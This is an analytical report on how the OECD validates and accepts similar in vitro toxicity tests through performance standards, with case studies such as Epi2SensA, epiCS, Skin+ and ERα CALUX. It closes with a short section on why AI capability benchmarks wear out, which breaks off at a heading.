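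The opposite error is also possible. If the genes represent different pathways, some sensitisers may act mainly through one pathway. Dibutyl aniline may be one of these. In EpiSensA's reference results, it reliably raised only IL-8, while ATF3 exceeded its cutoff in some runs but not others. A one-gene rule detects such a substance every time, but a two-gene rule misses it whenever the less reliable gene stays below its cutoff.

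The managers also cited as precedent the OECD's corrosion and eye irritation guidelines, which set different cutoffs for different tissues. This shows that a new tissue may need its own rule, but not that developers may choose the rule using the same results that decide whether the test passes. The earlier EpiDerm corrosion team had largely avoided doing so.

### What Guidance Document 34 allows

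Pellevoisin and colleagues rely on paragraph 108 of the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), or Guidance Document 34. According to this paragraph, in some cases at the end of a validation study "the data clearly indicate that the decision criteria need to be refined" so that the test predicts better. They say it specifically allows such changes, particularly for similar methods that use different tissues.

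The paragraph doesn't mention similar methods or tissues. It sets these conditions:

- The managers must fully document any adjustment made during the study and justify it scientifically.
- They must properly document any change to the decision criteria and clearly describe its effects and consequences.

The paragraph does not require the managers of the Epi2SensA study to confirm the new criteria on other chemicals, and they largely met the conditions it does set. They published both analyses, so anyone can see that the test failed under the original rules, and they gave reasons for each change. The conflicting dates and the two versions of the two-gene rule are gaps in the documentation, not concealment.

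The OECD is more cautious just before this passage, where it asks developers to define the criteria clearly in the optimised protocol used for the validation study. This implies that they settle the criteria before the study. ICCVAM's 2003 rule against developing the prediction model on the reference chemicals is stricter. Paragraph 108 is best understood as permission to learn from a study, and it would be a better rule if it also included a requirement to test what the developers had learned.

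### Whether the pass is sound

Choosing a rule after seeing the results makes it easier for a weak test to pass. Two viability thresholds and two gene rules give four combinations. A test with a true sensitivity of 75% and a true specificity of 65% has about a 12% chance of meeting the accuracy targets under any one combination. If the four results were independent, at least one would pass 40% of the time. But they come from the same measurements, so the chance of at least one pass is between 12% and 40%.

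The five peer reviewers wrote that the managers had changed the criteria "to better retrofit to the data" and that developers would normally do such work in prevalidation. They accepted the changes anyway, because the new rules did not alter the laboratory work and could not have influenced the study directors' decisions. That is a good reason to trust the measurements, but it doesn't show whether a rule chosen for these 20 chemicals will work as well on others.

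It is hard to judge from the study how much of the improvement would hold for new chemicals. The test made three more correct classifications out of 60. Correct classifications of sensitisers fell from 38 to 37, so the gain came entirely from the six non-sensitisers. Reproducibility improved more, from 23 consistent results out of 36 to 30. But a stricter rule for positives can raise reproducibility without making the test more informative, since a test that classified every chemical as harmless would be perfectly reproducible.

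The pass is also doubtful because it depended on MatTek, the most experienced and least independent participant. Without MatTek's results, the average within-laboratory reproducibility of Eurofins and BRT under the new rules is 79.2%, just below the target, and their average accuracy is exactly 85%. The performance standard requires more than two laboratories, so these averages can't determine whether the test passes.

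The reviewers also had concerns about independence. Staff from the testing laboratories, including the study directors, sat on the management team as observers, and the report didn't explain what they could discuss with one another. The reviewers also wanted independent audits of the electronic data in future studies. Small errors in the published tables support that request. For example, one table gives MatTek's accuracy as 95%, but the count beside it is 18 of 20, which is 90%.

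The obvious remedy is to test the new rules, unchanged, on other chemicals, and the managers asked MatTek to do this. Pellevoisin and colleagues report that a panel of 47 chemicals confirmed the test's performance, but the paper describing that work was still in preparation in March 2026. They don't give the results or say whether the 47 include the original 20, in which case only 27 would be new. The peer reviewers based their conclusion on the 20 reference chemicals alone.

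The published evidence makes it reasonable to believe that EpiSensA works on EpiDerm. The genes and their cutoffs are the same, Kao had used this tissue before, and sensitivity was adequate under both sets of rules. The specificity of 88.9% deserves much less confidence, because it is far above EpiSensA's 66.7% on the same list and comes from a rule that the managers chose after false positives had caused many of the missed targets.

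### What laboratories must now do

The OECD's *Commenting round on the EpiDerm-Epidermal Sensitisation Assay (Epi2SensA)* (2025) opened the proposal to public comment from 18 December 2025 to 5 February 2026. The national coordinators approved the validation and peer review reports in April. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) reports that Epi2SensA then entered TG 442D as Appendix 1C. MatTek's announcement, *Epi2SensA Method now included in OECD Test Guideline 442D*, describes a validation in "four independent laboratories", though MatTek was one of the four and another tested only eight chemicals.

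The protocol in the validation report includes both changes. A laboratory needs one valid run per substance, with three tissues at each concentration. The result is positive if at least two genes exceed their cutoffs at concentrations that leave 60% or more of the cells alive. For a negative result, the laboratory must have tested at least three concentrations, going up to either the highest that dissolves or disperses stably or one that leaves fewer than 60% of the cells alive.

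One passage of the report still uses the old definition of a negative result, under which no gene may exceed its cutoff. Combined with the new definition of a positive, this would leave a substance that raises exactly one gene above its cutoff unclassified. Another passage has the corrected wording, which allows one gene to do so. Laboratories will often encounter substances that raise only one gene, since single-gene results caused many of the inconsistencies in the study.

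The peer reviewers also recommended that the developers start work on borderline ranges for the four genes. Regulators have some further protection because they don't rely on Epi2SensA alone. One of the OECD's fixed procedures classifies a substance by the majority result of three tests, each covering a different step in the development of an allergy. The managers note that benzisothiazolinone would be correctly classified as a sensitiser if Epi2SensA were one of the three.

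## Peer review, adoption and ownership

A test can meet every target value and still not be part of a Test Guideline. *Performance validation of the KeraSkin™* reports that this Korean skin tissue fulfils all the TG 431 criteria for skin corrosion, but leaves the formal OECD evaluation for later. Its developers also found a second prediction model that gave more stable results. They kept the original model for compliance and proposed discussing the new one during the OECD evaluation. This was more cautious than the way Epi2SensA's managers handled their two-gene rule.

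### From dossier to Test Guideline

Each member country has a national coordinator who represents its regulators in the OECD's programme. The coordinators meet as a working party, usually in April, together with representatives of industry, environmental groups and animal welfare groups. A similar method normally goes through these steps:

1. A national coordinator submits a project proposal, often prepared with the developer.
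2. The working party decides whether to put the project on its work plan.
3. Independent experts review the dossier, unless they have already done so.
4. The OECD circulates the supporting data and a draft of the revised guideline for comment.
5. An expert group on the type of test resolves the comments.
6. The working party approves the revised guideline and sends it to the OECD's chemicals committee for final approval.

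Under Guidance Document 34, the dossier should explain how closely the protocol matches the validated method's and justify any departure from the list of reference chemicals. The OECD also asks for data from all studies, "whether successful or not". If the test uses a commercial component such as skin tissue, the developer must describe how the maker keeps batches consistent and how a customer can check them.

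The reviewers should have had no part in developing or validating the test and should not stand to gain from the outcome. They need not agree, but their report should describe any dissent. Their role is advisory. The sponsor of the validation study decides whether to recommend the test for acceptance, and the national coordinators decide whether to approve it.

### What reviewers asked of two skin tissues

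The OECD's *Reports of the Peer Reviews of the epiCS and SKIN+ Test Methods* (2019) show that reviewers have considerable discretion. Five experts assessed two tissues, epiCS (made by CellSystems in Germany) and Skin+ (made by Sterlab in France), against 13 criteria for use in skin irritation tests. One of the experts, John Harbell, had commented on ICCVAM's draft standard in 2003, and another, Hajime Kojima, later co-authored the Epi2SensA study, so the pool of qualified reviewers seems to be small.

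epiCS had already fallen short once. The standard requires each laboratory to get consistent results for at least 90% of the chemicals, with no more than five runs per chemical. A US laboratory exceeded five runs for two chemicals. In 2016, ECVAM's scientific advisory committee therefore left both out, so the laboratory had 16 consistent results out of 18, or 89%.

The laboratory then provided a letter and photographs to show that technical errors had made the extra runs necessary. For example, some tissues were contaminated, and in one case the technician had not applied the positive control. The five reviewers disregarded the faulty runs and concluded that epiCS met the target. If both chemicals then counted as consistent, the figure would be 18 out of 20, or 90%.

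This was a reasonable decision. When a tissue is contaminated or the positive control is missing, a customer's laboratory can see that the run is invalid and repeat it. But with the suspected dilution mistake in the Epi2SensA study, a customer couldn't have told from the run that the negative result was wrong. The reviewers' other argument for epiCS was weaker. They wrote that a "margin of tolerance" should apply to similar tests, but if reviewers can add a margin after seeing the results, developers don't know the minimum they have to meet.

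Skin+ had a more serious problem because Sterlab had used all 20 reference chemicals to develop the test and had tried no others, although TG 439 tells developers not to do this. In February 2018, the reviewers recommended testing more chemicals. They chose 17 with the help of an independent statistician, a Belgian institute distributed them, and Sterlab tested them blind. Across all 37 chemicals, Skin+ detected 15 of 16 irritants and correctly classified 16 of 21 non-irritants, so it must have detected at least five of the six new irritants.

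The statistician's report on the new chemicals is dated May 2018, only three months after the request. Epi2SensA's reviewers could have asked for a similar check of the two-gene rule but did not.

CellSystems had also used 19 of the 20 reference chemicals during development, but along with 25 others. The reviewers accepted this, although they would have preferred a blind test on new chemicals. Breaking the rule against developing a test on the reference chemicals therefore doesn't disqualify the test in practice, but reviewers may ask for more data.

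The reviewers supported Skin+ only for use within Europe, because they had no data on the condition of the tissue after a long journey. For shipments to other continents, they recommended checking the tissue's barrier again on arrival.

### When other countries must accept the data

Adoption matters commercially because of Mutual Acceptance of Data. The first part of the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) makes this acceptance legally binding, but the receiving country may still interpret the results in its own way.

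A similar method that meets its performance standard still needs OECD review and adoption. In TG 439, the OECD (2021) guarantees Mutual Acceptance of Data for such methods only "if these test methods have been reviewed and adopted by OECD". The same condition appears in the performance standard for two skin allergy tests that measure how chemicals bind to proteins. According to the text reproduced in Chemycal's *OECD Standards for in vitro skin sensitization* (2018), the OECD adds a similar method only after a review confirms that it has all the essential components and reaches the target values.

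Suppose a Korean manufacturer tested a solvent for skin irritation on KeraSkin in 2020, before the OECD added that test to TG 439. Korea's regulator could have accepted the result, but a Canadian regulator could have asked for another test. If the manufacturer had run the test after adoption and followed good laboratory practice, Canada would have had to accept the data.

A similar method has the same standing as the original once the OECD has listed it. A laboratory can use any of the tests in TG 439 to meet a country's requirement for a laboratory test of skin irritation.

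The OECD estimated in 2019 that Mutual Acceptance of Data saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. That figure covers the whole system, which includes more than 160 test methods, so it gives little idea of how much performance standards save.

### How much time the shorter route saves

The clearest comparison is between EPISKIN's skin irritation test and the similar tests that followed it. The table also includes two skin allergy tests. The last column gives the time from the end of the laboratory study, or from the first known review or submission, to OECD approval.

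| Test | Laboratory study | OECD approval or adoption | Time after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPISKIN, skin irritation (reference method) | 2003–2006 | July 2010 | About 4 years |
| epiCS, skin irritation | Before its first review in June 2016 | April 2019 | At least 2 years 10 months |
| Skin+, skin irritation | Before its submission in June 2015 | April 2019 | At least 3 years 10 months |
| KeraSkin, skin irritation | 2018–2019 | April 2021 | 1 to 2 years |
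| LLNA: BrdU-FCM, skin allergy | 2012–2015 | April 2018 | About 3 years |
| Epi2SensA, skin allergy | 2024–2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |

The shorter route saves laboratory work. EPISKIN's validation study took about three years and covered 58 chemicals, while KeraSkin's took two years at most and covered 20. Review and approval times vary much more. Skin+ took about as long as EPISKIN to review and approve, even though the OECD had to write a new guideline for EPISKIN and adapt it to a new definition of an irritant.

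Much of the delay for epiCS and Skin+ came from gaps in the evidence. In December 2015, ECVAM asked Sterlab for a statistical report and an explanation of why cell survival figures from two of the three laboratories did not match, although the mismatch changed no classifications. Sterlab suggested that the laboratories had used different spreadsheet software, then hired an independent statistician to check the data. CellSystems had to investigate the faulty runs and improve its shipping.

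The OECD's annual cycle added further delay. The reviewers finished their report on epiCS in March 2018, but the OECD didn't circulate the draft guideline until October. The expert group discussed the comments in November, and the national coordinators approved the draft in April 2019. Approval therefore came 13 months after the favourable review, with no further laboratory work in between.

KeraSkin had a cleaner record. *Me-too validation study for in vitro skin irritation test*, by Han, Kim and colleagues, reports that its three laboratories got consistent results for 100%, 100% and 95% of the 20 chemicals and agreed with one another on all of them. KeraSkin also had strong official support from South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, which had developed the test as a research project, and from the Korean validation centre, which organised the study. According to an OECD progress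 report, *Test Guidelines*, the expert group's discussion took place in October 2020, only six months before approval.

The dates for phototoxicity are less complete. The national coordinators approved TG 498, which uses EpiDerm as its reference method, in April 2021. The OECD's *Peer Review Report on Inclusion of KeraSkin Phototoxicity Assay* (2026) followed in July 2026. Slankster-Schmierer's announcement lists the test among that year's additions but doesn't give the dates of the laboratory study, so it isn't clear how much of the five years was research and how much was review. The developers may also have started late.

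These few cases can't show how long the same tests would have taken without a performance standard, and they leave out tests that developers abandoned. A developer can still reasonably expect to test far fewer chemicals, but approval may take several years, especially if the dossier is incomplete.

### Patents and the risk of a monopoly

Under paragraph 45 of Guidance Document 34, a performance standard is also meant to prevent a monopoly by letting rivals compete with a patented test.

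Competing tests have appeared for skin irritation. TG 439 included three tests in 2010 and four in a later version (OECD, 2013). epiCS and Skin+ brought the total to six in 2019, and KeraSkin made it seven in 2021. Competing tests have appeared more slowly for phototoxicity, where EpiDerm had one competitor after five years.

Competing tests are more likely to secure supply than to lower prices. The reviewers of epiCS found that it cost about as much as the tests already in TG 439, and they had no prices for Skin+. They also noted that another tissue would help if a maker stopped production or couldn't supply a region, as had happened with Skin² and EPISKIN in the 1990s.

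A performance standard is less effective against a monopoly when a patent covers an essential component. Companies can grow their own layered human skin without copying EPISKIN's tissue. But if a patent covers the measurement of a particular set of genes, and the standard requires every similar test to measure them, a rival can't meet the standard without a licence from the company it wants to compete with.

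The OECD dealt with licences in its *Guiding Principles on Good Practices for the Availability/Distribution of Protected Elements* (2019). A protected element is any part of a test, such as a cell line, a reagent or an algorithm, that others may use only with the rights holder's permission. By 2019, many guidelines for laboratory tests already contained such elements, so the OECD had shifted from avoiding dependence on a unique patented process to controlling the terms on which laboratories could use it.

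A developer who proposes a test with protected elements should identify them and commit to licensing them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The commitment extends to developers of similar tests, which helps with the problem of patented genes. It is irrevocable, and anyone who later buys the rights must honour it.

The principles also address the market power that a guideline can create. Suppose a patented reagent saves a laboratory €40 per test compared with the best alternative. The laboratory would normally pay up to €40 extra for it. If the OECD makes the reagent compulsory, the owner could charge €400, because the laboratory no longer has an alternative. Under the OECD's principles, the fee should reflect what the reagent contributes, excluding the extra value it gains from being in the guideline. The OECD also discourages large upfront payments, which would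 keep out small laboratories.

Enforcement is weak, however. The OECD doesn't check whether a developer's licensing terms are fair. It can cancel a guideline if the developer breaks the commitment, but this would also harm laboratories that rely on the test. This threat is more credible when performance standards have allowed a rival test into the guideline, because the OECD could then remove one test and laboratories could use the other.

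Secrecy is a separate problem from ownership, because a patent must disclose enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, but a company can keep a trade secret from the regulators who have to judge the test. The OECD warns that it may reject a project if the developer withholds essential information. In April 2021, the national coordinators agreed on a policy for disclosing confidential information, so that reviewers can examine the data while a developer looks for another form of protection.

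### Checks after acceptance

Laboratories practise on a list of proficiency chemicals before using an accepted test, and these lists need updating from time to time. ChemRadar reports that Korea revised its phototoxicity guideline in March 2024 because information about the proficiency chemicals and the solvents had changed.

The maker of a tissue must keep checking its batches. For epiCS and Skin+, the reviewers wanted the makers to keep measuring how long the tissue resists the detergent Triton X-100. Sterlab, which makes Skin+, accepts a batch only if the detergent takes between four and nine hours to halve cell survival. ICCVAM's 2004 corrosion standard set no such limits. The reviewers also asked Sterlab to calculate this time from the measurements just before and just after survival reaches half. Cell survival may stay high for hours and then fall quickly, so a straight line through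 all the measurements could give the wrong time.

Paragraph 43 of Guidance Document 34 recommends monitoring control substances for drift, but a laboratory that bases its acceptable range on its own recent results could miss a slow change. Suppose a positive control leaves 10% of the cells alive in the first year, 13% in the second and 16% in the third. If the laboratory recalculates the range each year, every run may pass even though the tissue has become more resistant. Comparing results with the original range would reveal the change.

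Paragraph 43 also covers reassessment of the test itself. Reviews may be periodic, to check whether results collected since the last one have changed the assessment, or a new scientific finding may prompt one. The OECD sets no timetable and doesn't say who should start a review. There appears to be no published case of the OECD using this paragraph to reconsider a similar method it had already accepted.

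In April 2021, the OECD's national coordinators extended TG 494, an eye irritation test on human corneal cells, to solid chemicals. They also approved a review of data from the LLNA: BrdU-ELISA to help revise the United Nations criteria for classifying how strongly substances cause allergies. The OECD sometimes withdraws guidelines. Its list of amendments records nine deletions between 2001 and 2016, without giving the reasons.

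The lack of reassessments isn't good evidence that the accepted tests have no problems. Once a laboratory test has replaced an animal test, new substances usually have no animal result for comparison, so an error may go unnoticed until people are harmed. An error found in one test may also mean reviewing others. If EPISKIN turned out to miss an important class of irritants, for example, regulators would need to check the other tests in TG 439, because they use similar tissues and had to reach minimum values based on EPISKIN's results.

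## Extending performance standards to tests that use different technology

All seven skin irritation tests in TG 439 put a substance on layered human skin and measure how many cells survive. The three parts of a performance standard are easy to apply to tests this similar. Reviewers can compare each tissue with EPISKIN's, and laboratories can put every reference chemical on every tissue and check the results against the same rabbit data. But a test that detects the same biological effect with a different kind of cell, or by measuring a different molecule, would lack some of the essential components by design, and the original test's target values might not suit it.

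The OECD's national coordinators discussed this problem at a workshop in December 2022. According to the *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023), performance standards had worked well where a test replaced an animal test one for one, or where tests used the same technology to measure the same effect. One-for-one replacement helps because everybody agrees on what the test should predict. Many newer tests measure only one step on the way to harm, so there is no single animal result to compare them with.

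### How TG 455 came to cover several cell lines

The OECD had already applied the rule more loosely in TG 455, its guideline on the oestrogen receptor. This protein switches on certain genes when the hormone oestrogen binds to it. A chemical that has the same effect is an agonist, and one that blocks it is an antagonist. Both can disturb development and reproduction.

The tests in TG 455 use cells with an added "reporter" gene for luciferase, the enzyme that lets fireflies glow. If a chemical activates the receptor, the cells produce luciferase. The technician then adds a substance that gives off light when it reacts with luciferase, and measures the brightness.

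The first edition, the OECD's *Test No. 455* (2009), covered one test, which Japan had validated, on a cell line from a human cervical tumour. ICCVAM then evaluated an American test, BG1Luc, on another cell line. In October 2012, the OECD rewrote the guideline as *Performance-Based Test Guideline for Stably Transfected Transactivation In Vitro Assays* (2012) to cover both tests. The main text describes this type of test in general, and annexes give the two protocols. On the same day, the OECD adopted a separate guideline for BG1Luc, *Test No. 457* (2012), which also covered antagonists. It deleted that guideline in January 2018, by which time TG 455 covered antagonists too.

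TG 455 has few essential components. The cells must contain the alpha form of the oestrogen receptor, either natural or added, and a permanently inserted reporter gene controlled by the DNA sequence to which the receptor binds. The OECD doesn't specify which tissue the cells should come from, and it mentions reporters that produce a fluorescent protein or a blue dye as alternatives to luciferase.

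Taken literally, this component list would admit tests that use yeast cells with an added human receptor. But an expert panel had advised ICCVAM a decade earlier not to pursue yeast tests, because many substances pass poorly through the yeast cell wall. The panel also advised against tests that measure cell proliferation, because cells can multiply for reasons unrelated to the receptor. The list would exclude proliferation tests because they have no reporter gene, but reviewers would need the reference chemicals or their own judgement to exclude a poor yeast test.

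The two original tests correctly classified all 34 chemicals that were tested in both, 26 as agonists and 8 as non-agonists. This is a much better record than that of the skin tests, partly because the OECD based the right answers on published results from similar cell tests, receptor-binding tests and, for some chemicals, the uterotrophic assay, which measures growth of the uterus in rodents. Two plasticisers, butylbenzyl phthalate and di-n-butyl phthalate, count as agonists even though their uterotrophic results were negative. Passing therefore shows that a test detects receptor activation, but not that it predicts effects in animals, so the OECD proposes using the tests to screen chemicals and decide which to study further.

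### The admission of ERα CALUX

BioDetection Systems, a Dutch company, used the performance standard to propose a third test, ERα CALUX, which uses human bone cancer cells. The OECD's *Report of the validation of the (anti-) ERα CALUX bioassay* (2016) describes a study in three laboratories that tested 22 chemicals for agonist activity and 11 for antagonist activity. The Dutch public health institute coded the vials for the comparison between laboratories.

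All three laboratories detected all 16 agonists on the list. They agreed on 21 of the 22 chemicals (95%), differing only on linuron, a weedkiller that should have been negative. The laboratory that the OECD's report describes as differing from the other two was the one that got the expected result. The other two found linuron mildly positive, although all eight earlier studies cited in TG 455 had found it negative. The new cells may be more sensitive, or the two positive results may be wrong.

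The laboratories agreed on every antagonist result, but this is weak evidence because the list contains only three antagonists. Two of them, tamoxifen and 4-hydroxytamoxifen, also served as the test's reference standard and positive control, so any run in which they failed would have been invalid. Even if we count all three, a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%.

The study also departed from the standard, which requires three independent runs to measure reproducibility. The managers counted the preliminary run, meant mainly for finding suitable concentrations, as one of the three. For 14 of the 22 agonist-list chemicals, they compared the laboratories on only two runs. The national coordinators had no comments on the report and approved it in April 2016, which allowed the test to be added to TG 455.

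| Test | Source of the cells | Route into TG 455 |
|---|---|---|
| STTA | Cervical cancer | Full validation; original guideline, 2009 |
| BG1Luc, now VM7Luc | Breast cancer, originally thought to be ovarian | Full validation; added in 2012 |
| ERα CALUX | Bone cancer | Study under the performance standard; report approved in 2016 |

The correction in the second row came two months after that approval. Mike Denison's laboratory, which had developed the test, announced in *BG1Luc4E2 cells are being renamed VM7Luc4E2 cells* (2016) that DNA analysis had identified its "ovarian" cells as a variant of a breast cancer line. The notice adds that this doesn't affect the published validation studies, which seems right because those studies tested these same cells. The summary of the OECD's *Test No. 455* (2021) still describes the cells as ovarian.

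The mistake is a good argument against listing components that don't matter. ICCVAM originally wrote its performance standard for tests on ovarian cell lines. If the OECD had kept this restriction when it adapted the standard, the test ICCVAM had based it on would not have qualified. But the origin of the cells can matter for other tests. In a 2014 paper attached to the notice, Yin Li and colleagues found that true ovarian cells and the mislabelled ones responded similarly in reporter tests, while oestrogen changed the activity of largely different sets of the cells' own genes. A standard for tests that measure those genes would need to specify the cells in much more detail.

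### Guidelines that group tests by key event

The skin allergy guidelines group tests that have less in common than those in TG 455. Toxicologists describe the development of an allergy as a series of key events, which are measurable biological steps towards harm. The OECD has a guideline for each of three early key events.

| Guideline | Key event | Examples of what the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
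| TG 442C | The chemical binds to proteins in the skin | How much of a small synthetic protein fragment the chemical uses up |
| TG 442D | Skin cells respond | Light from a reporter gene, or the activity of four genes |
| TG 442E | Dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system, become active | Proteins that appear on the cell surface |

TG 442D covers both KeratinoSens, which uses a single cell line that produces luciferase, and EpiSensA, which uses layered skin tissue and no reporter gene. They share a guideline because both detect a response in skin cells.

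Tests that share a guideline are not necessarily similar enough to be accepted without full revalidation, and EpiSensA has its own performance standard. A developer who detected the same response in a new way, such as by measuring a protein that the cells release, could not use that standard without measuring the genes that EpiSensA measures.

The tests in these guidelines also have a more limited use than those in TG 439, because regulators combine the results of several tests. A laboratory that replaces KeratinoSens with EpiSensA changes one part of a larger procedure, and the effect of that change depends on the other parts.

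### Defining the components by biology

At the 2022 workshop, which had 56 participants from 22 delegations, some discussion groups suggested that a performance standard could define the essential components by the biology, without specifying the technology. A standard for the second key event might require living human skin cells and a measurement of their early response to a sensitiser, instead of layered tissue and four named genes. The essential components could also include evidence that the cells are mature and that the test system stays stable.

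One advantage of including different technologies is that the same standard could cover tests useful for checking each other's results. If a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor but blocks luciferase, reporter tests that use luciferase would all miss it, but a test that measures receptor activation with antibodies could still detect it.

The drawback of a broader standard is that reviewers would have fewer concrete features to check. They would have to rely more on the reference chemicals, but a short list is least convincing when two tests work differently. The workshop participants agreed that they needed examples of how a broader standard might work. They also had not settled how to define the biology. In replies to questions before the workshop, several coordinators wanted to start from the test's purpose and biological relevance. Some thought that a known sequence of key events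 would help, but one coordinator pointed out that the skin irritation tests had not needed one.

Another reply warned that if the first accepted test sets the target values, later tests that measure the same key event in a different way may face an "inappropriate comparison of performance". In skin allergy testing, for example, EpiSensA's main advantage is with substances that don't dissolve well in water. If the OECD had based a single standard for skin cell responses on a test that handles these substances poorly, the standard's compilers would probably have left them off the list, and EpiSensA would have received no credit for them.

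One coordinator accepted the first test as a benchmark, but only for reproducibility and for how easily other laboratories can learn the method. This is sensible because it is reasonable to require equally consistent results from two tests even if they measure different molecules, but their accuracy should be judged against independent evidence about the chemicals. Another respondent added that the standard should account for how much uncertainty regulators already accept in animal tests.

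### A larger pool of reference chemicals

Under the current rule, every developer tests the same short list. One coordinator suggested letting developers choose from a somewhat larger set of suitable chemicals, provided their selection met criteria for mechanism, potency, and physical and chemical properties. This would make validation cheaper and help when a chemical is no longer on sale. In the workshop itself, some participants thought that covering different types of chemical mattered more than the number tested. They also suggested adding chemicals to the set as laboratories used a test and produced new data.

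Drawing the study's chemicals at random from a larger pool could make it harder to fit a test to them. With a fixed list of 20, a developer might have tuned the test on every chemical in the study. If the developer has instead tuned it on 20 chemicals from a pool of 60, and an independent body then draws 20 at random, only about seven of those drawn will be ones the developer used.

Letting the developer choose the chemicals could instead make the test look more accurate than it is. If the pool contains 40 sensitisers and the test detects 75% of them, the developer can find the 30 that it detects and pick 14 of these for a perfect score. Criteria for potency and chemical type would make this harder, but wouldn't prevent it if the developer had already tried the whole pool. An independent body should therefore choose the chemicals, and developers should disclose which ones they have used before.

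Some selections may also be harder than others, so the same test could meet an 85% target on an easy selection and miss it on one with more borderline chemicals. Regulators could reduce this problem by running the reference method on the whole pool in advance, then comparing its results with the new test's on the selected chemicals.

The coordinators disagreed about how necessary a list was. Several considered a minimum list essential, and one wrote that it should be mandatory but different for each type of harm. Another thought general reference chemicals unsuitable, because too few have reliable animal data and tests "might be trained for the reference substances". The worry about training is realistic, because Sterlab developed Skin+ on all 20 of its reference chemicals. But without any chemicals in common, reviewers could hardly tell whether two tests gave comparable results. A few fixed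 chemicals plus an independent draw from a pool would address the concerns about both training and comparability.

The supply of chemicals limits this solution. A pool can't be large if scientists know of only a few suitable substances, as the three antagonists in the ERα CALUX study suggest. Harmless chemicals are a particular problem because, according to the OECD, identifying them is difficult and labour-intensive, with little prospect of automation.

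### Whether sensitivity and specificity still make sense

The workshop groups also questioned whether sensitivity and specificity were still suitable targets for a test that measures only one mechanism and forms part of a battery, a set of tests whose results regulators combine.

Suppose that 100 chemicals disturb the hormones of rats, but only 40 do so by activating the oestrogen receptor. The others might, for example, block the production of a hormone. A perfect receptor test would detect only those 40, so its sensitivity would be 40% against the rat results but 100% against chemicals known to activate the receptor. The lower figure does not indicate a flaw in the test. Sensitivity should still be measured, but against different reference data. Tests under TG 455 are already judged mainly by the mechanism.

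The battery as a whole still needs an accuracy figure, because regulators will act on its result. *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* (Kovatch, 2024), a talk by the US national coordinator, raised the possibility of using two sets of reference chemicals. One set, chosen for the mechanism, would test each method, and the other, chosen for the harm, would test the combination. *Screening chemicals for estrogen receptor bioactivity using a computational model* (Browne, 2015) describes a combined assessment in which a model used results from 18 oestrogen receptor tests to separate real activity from cell death and from interference with individual tests. The model gave each chemical a score from 0 (inactive) to 1 (as active as the natural hormone) and was 86% to 93% accurate on reference chemicals.

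Even a test with the right sensitivity and specificity may be a poor substitute within a battery if it makes the same errors as another test in the battery. If three tests are each correct 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority result is correct about 90% of the time. If one is replaced with a new test that is also correct 80% of the time but makes exactly the same errors as one of the remaining two, those two tests always form the majority, and the battery's accuracy falls to 80%. A performance standard for part of a battery should therefore compare errors chemical by chemical, and the developer should recalculate the combined result with the new test in place.

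The workshop groups had a different objection to using sensitivity and specificity for tests that give continuous results, such as the concentration at which cells respond. Both measures require a yes-or-no result, which depends on a cutoff. In TG 455, the Japanese test counts a chemical as positive if it produces at least 10% of the response to oestradiol, the main natural oestrogen. The pesticide methoxychlor and the preservative ethyl paraben both reach 10% but not 50%. Raising the cutoff to 50% would make both false negatives, even though the cells' responses would be unchanged.

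An alternative is to compare concentrations directly. In the ERα CALUX study, the concentrations that produced half of each chemical's maximum effect correlated closely with those from BG1Luc (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). But the correlation would be just as high if one test always needed ten times as much of the chemical, so a standard would also need to limit how far the concentrations can differ between tests.

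The study's figures for variation between laboratories are also easy to misread. The OECD reports an average variation of 3.4% for agonists, but calculated it from the logarithms of the concentrations. For a chemical that works at 10 nanomolar, 3.4% on this scale means that concentrations typically differ by a factor of almost two. The percentage also depends on the units, so the same results would vary by 3.4% in moles per litre but by about 14% in micromoles per litre. A maximum ratio, such as a twofold difference between laboratories, would be a clearer target.

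The workshop groups expected other measures to remain important for every test, including reproducibility over time, variability around cutoffs, the statistical power to detect an effect large enough to matter, and how well the method transfers to other laboratories. These would make useful targets, but they mostly show whether a test is dependable. A test can meet all of them and still measure the wrong thing, so regulators would need some check against chemicals with known effects.

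### Where the revision of Guidance Document 34 stands

The OECD's rules for performance standards are still those in Guidance Document 34, which dates from 2005. In 2023, the national coordinators accepted a project to revise the document, and an expert group has been working on the text since then. The United States, the Netherlands and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lead the project.

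In his September 2024 talk, Kovatch listed the main priorities, including guidance on combining tests, ways to assess relevance beyond accuracy, and whether a study always needs three or more laboratories and a large set of chemicals. Performance standards were not on that list, but "evolution of the concept of performance standard" appeared among the activities that followed from another OECD workshop, held in December 2023.

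The European Society of Toxicology In Vitro (ESTIV) included a session on the revision in its 2026 congress. The programme entry, ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, gives 2027 as the expected completion date. According to the entry, the revision will include clearer criteria for when a test is ready for validation, more practical advice on training laboratories, and guidance on fixed procedures for combining results. Neither the description nor the titles of the five talks mention performance standards, but the entry is too short to show what the final text will contain.

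The 2005 definition applies until the OECD adopts a revision. Developers have no agreed short route to acceptance for a test that shares a biological target with an accepted test but lacks the components in the accepted test's performance standard.

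## How AI capability tests are revised and replaced now

The organisations that test AI models revise their tests much more often than the OECD does, and they have few written rules for doing so. A capability test, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. The tester gives the tasks to an AI model through a harness, the software, tools and settings around the model. The result is usually reported as the percentage of tasks the model solves. Toxicologists use a list of reference chemicals to judge a new test, but a benchmark's list of tasks is the test itself, so changing the list changes what a score means.

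### Why AI tests wear out

New AI models generally solve more tasks than older ones, whereas chemicals don't get better at passing a skin irritation test. Once the best models solve nearly all of a capability test's tasks, the test can no longer show which model is better or how much a new one has gained.

Test answers also leak into training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and code, much of it from the internet. If that material includes a task and its solution, a model may reproduce the solution instead of working it out. Blind coding can't prevent this, just as it can't undo fitting a toxicity test to a published list.

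Finally, some tasks are faulty. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions and formatting problems that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Such faults matter little when scores are low, but more as scores rise. If 10 tasks in 100 are impossible to pass, a model that solves 20 has 80 failures, 70 of them on valid tasks. A model that solves 88 has 12 failures, only two of them on valid tasks.

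### METR's new set of tasks

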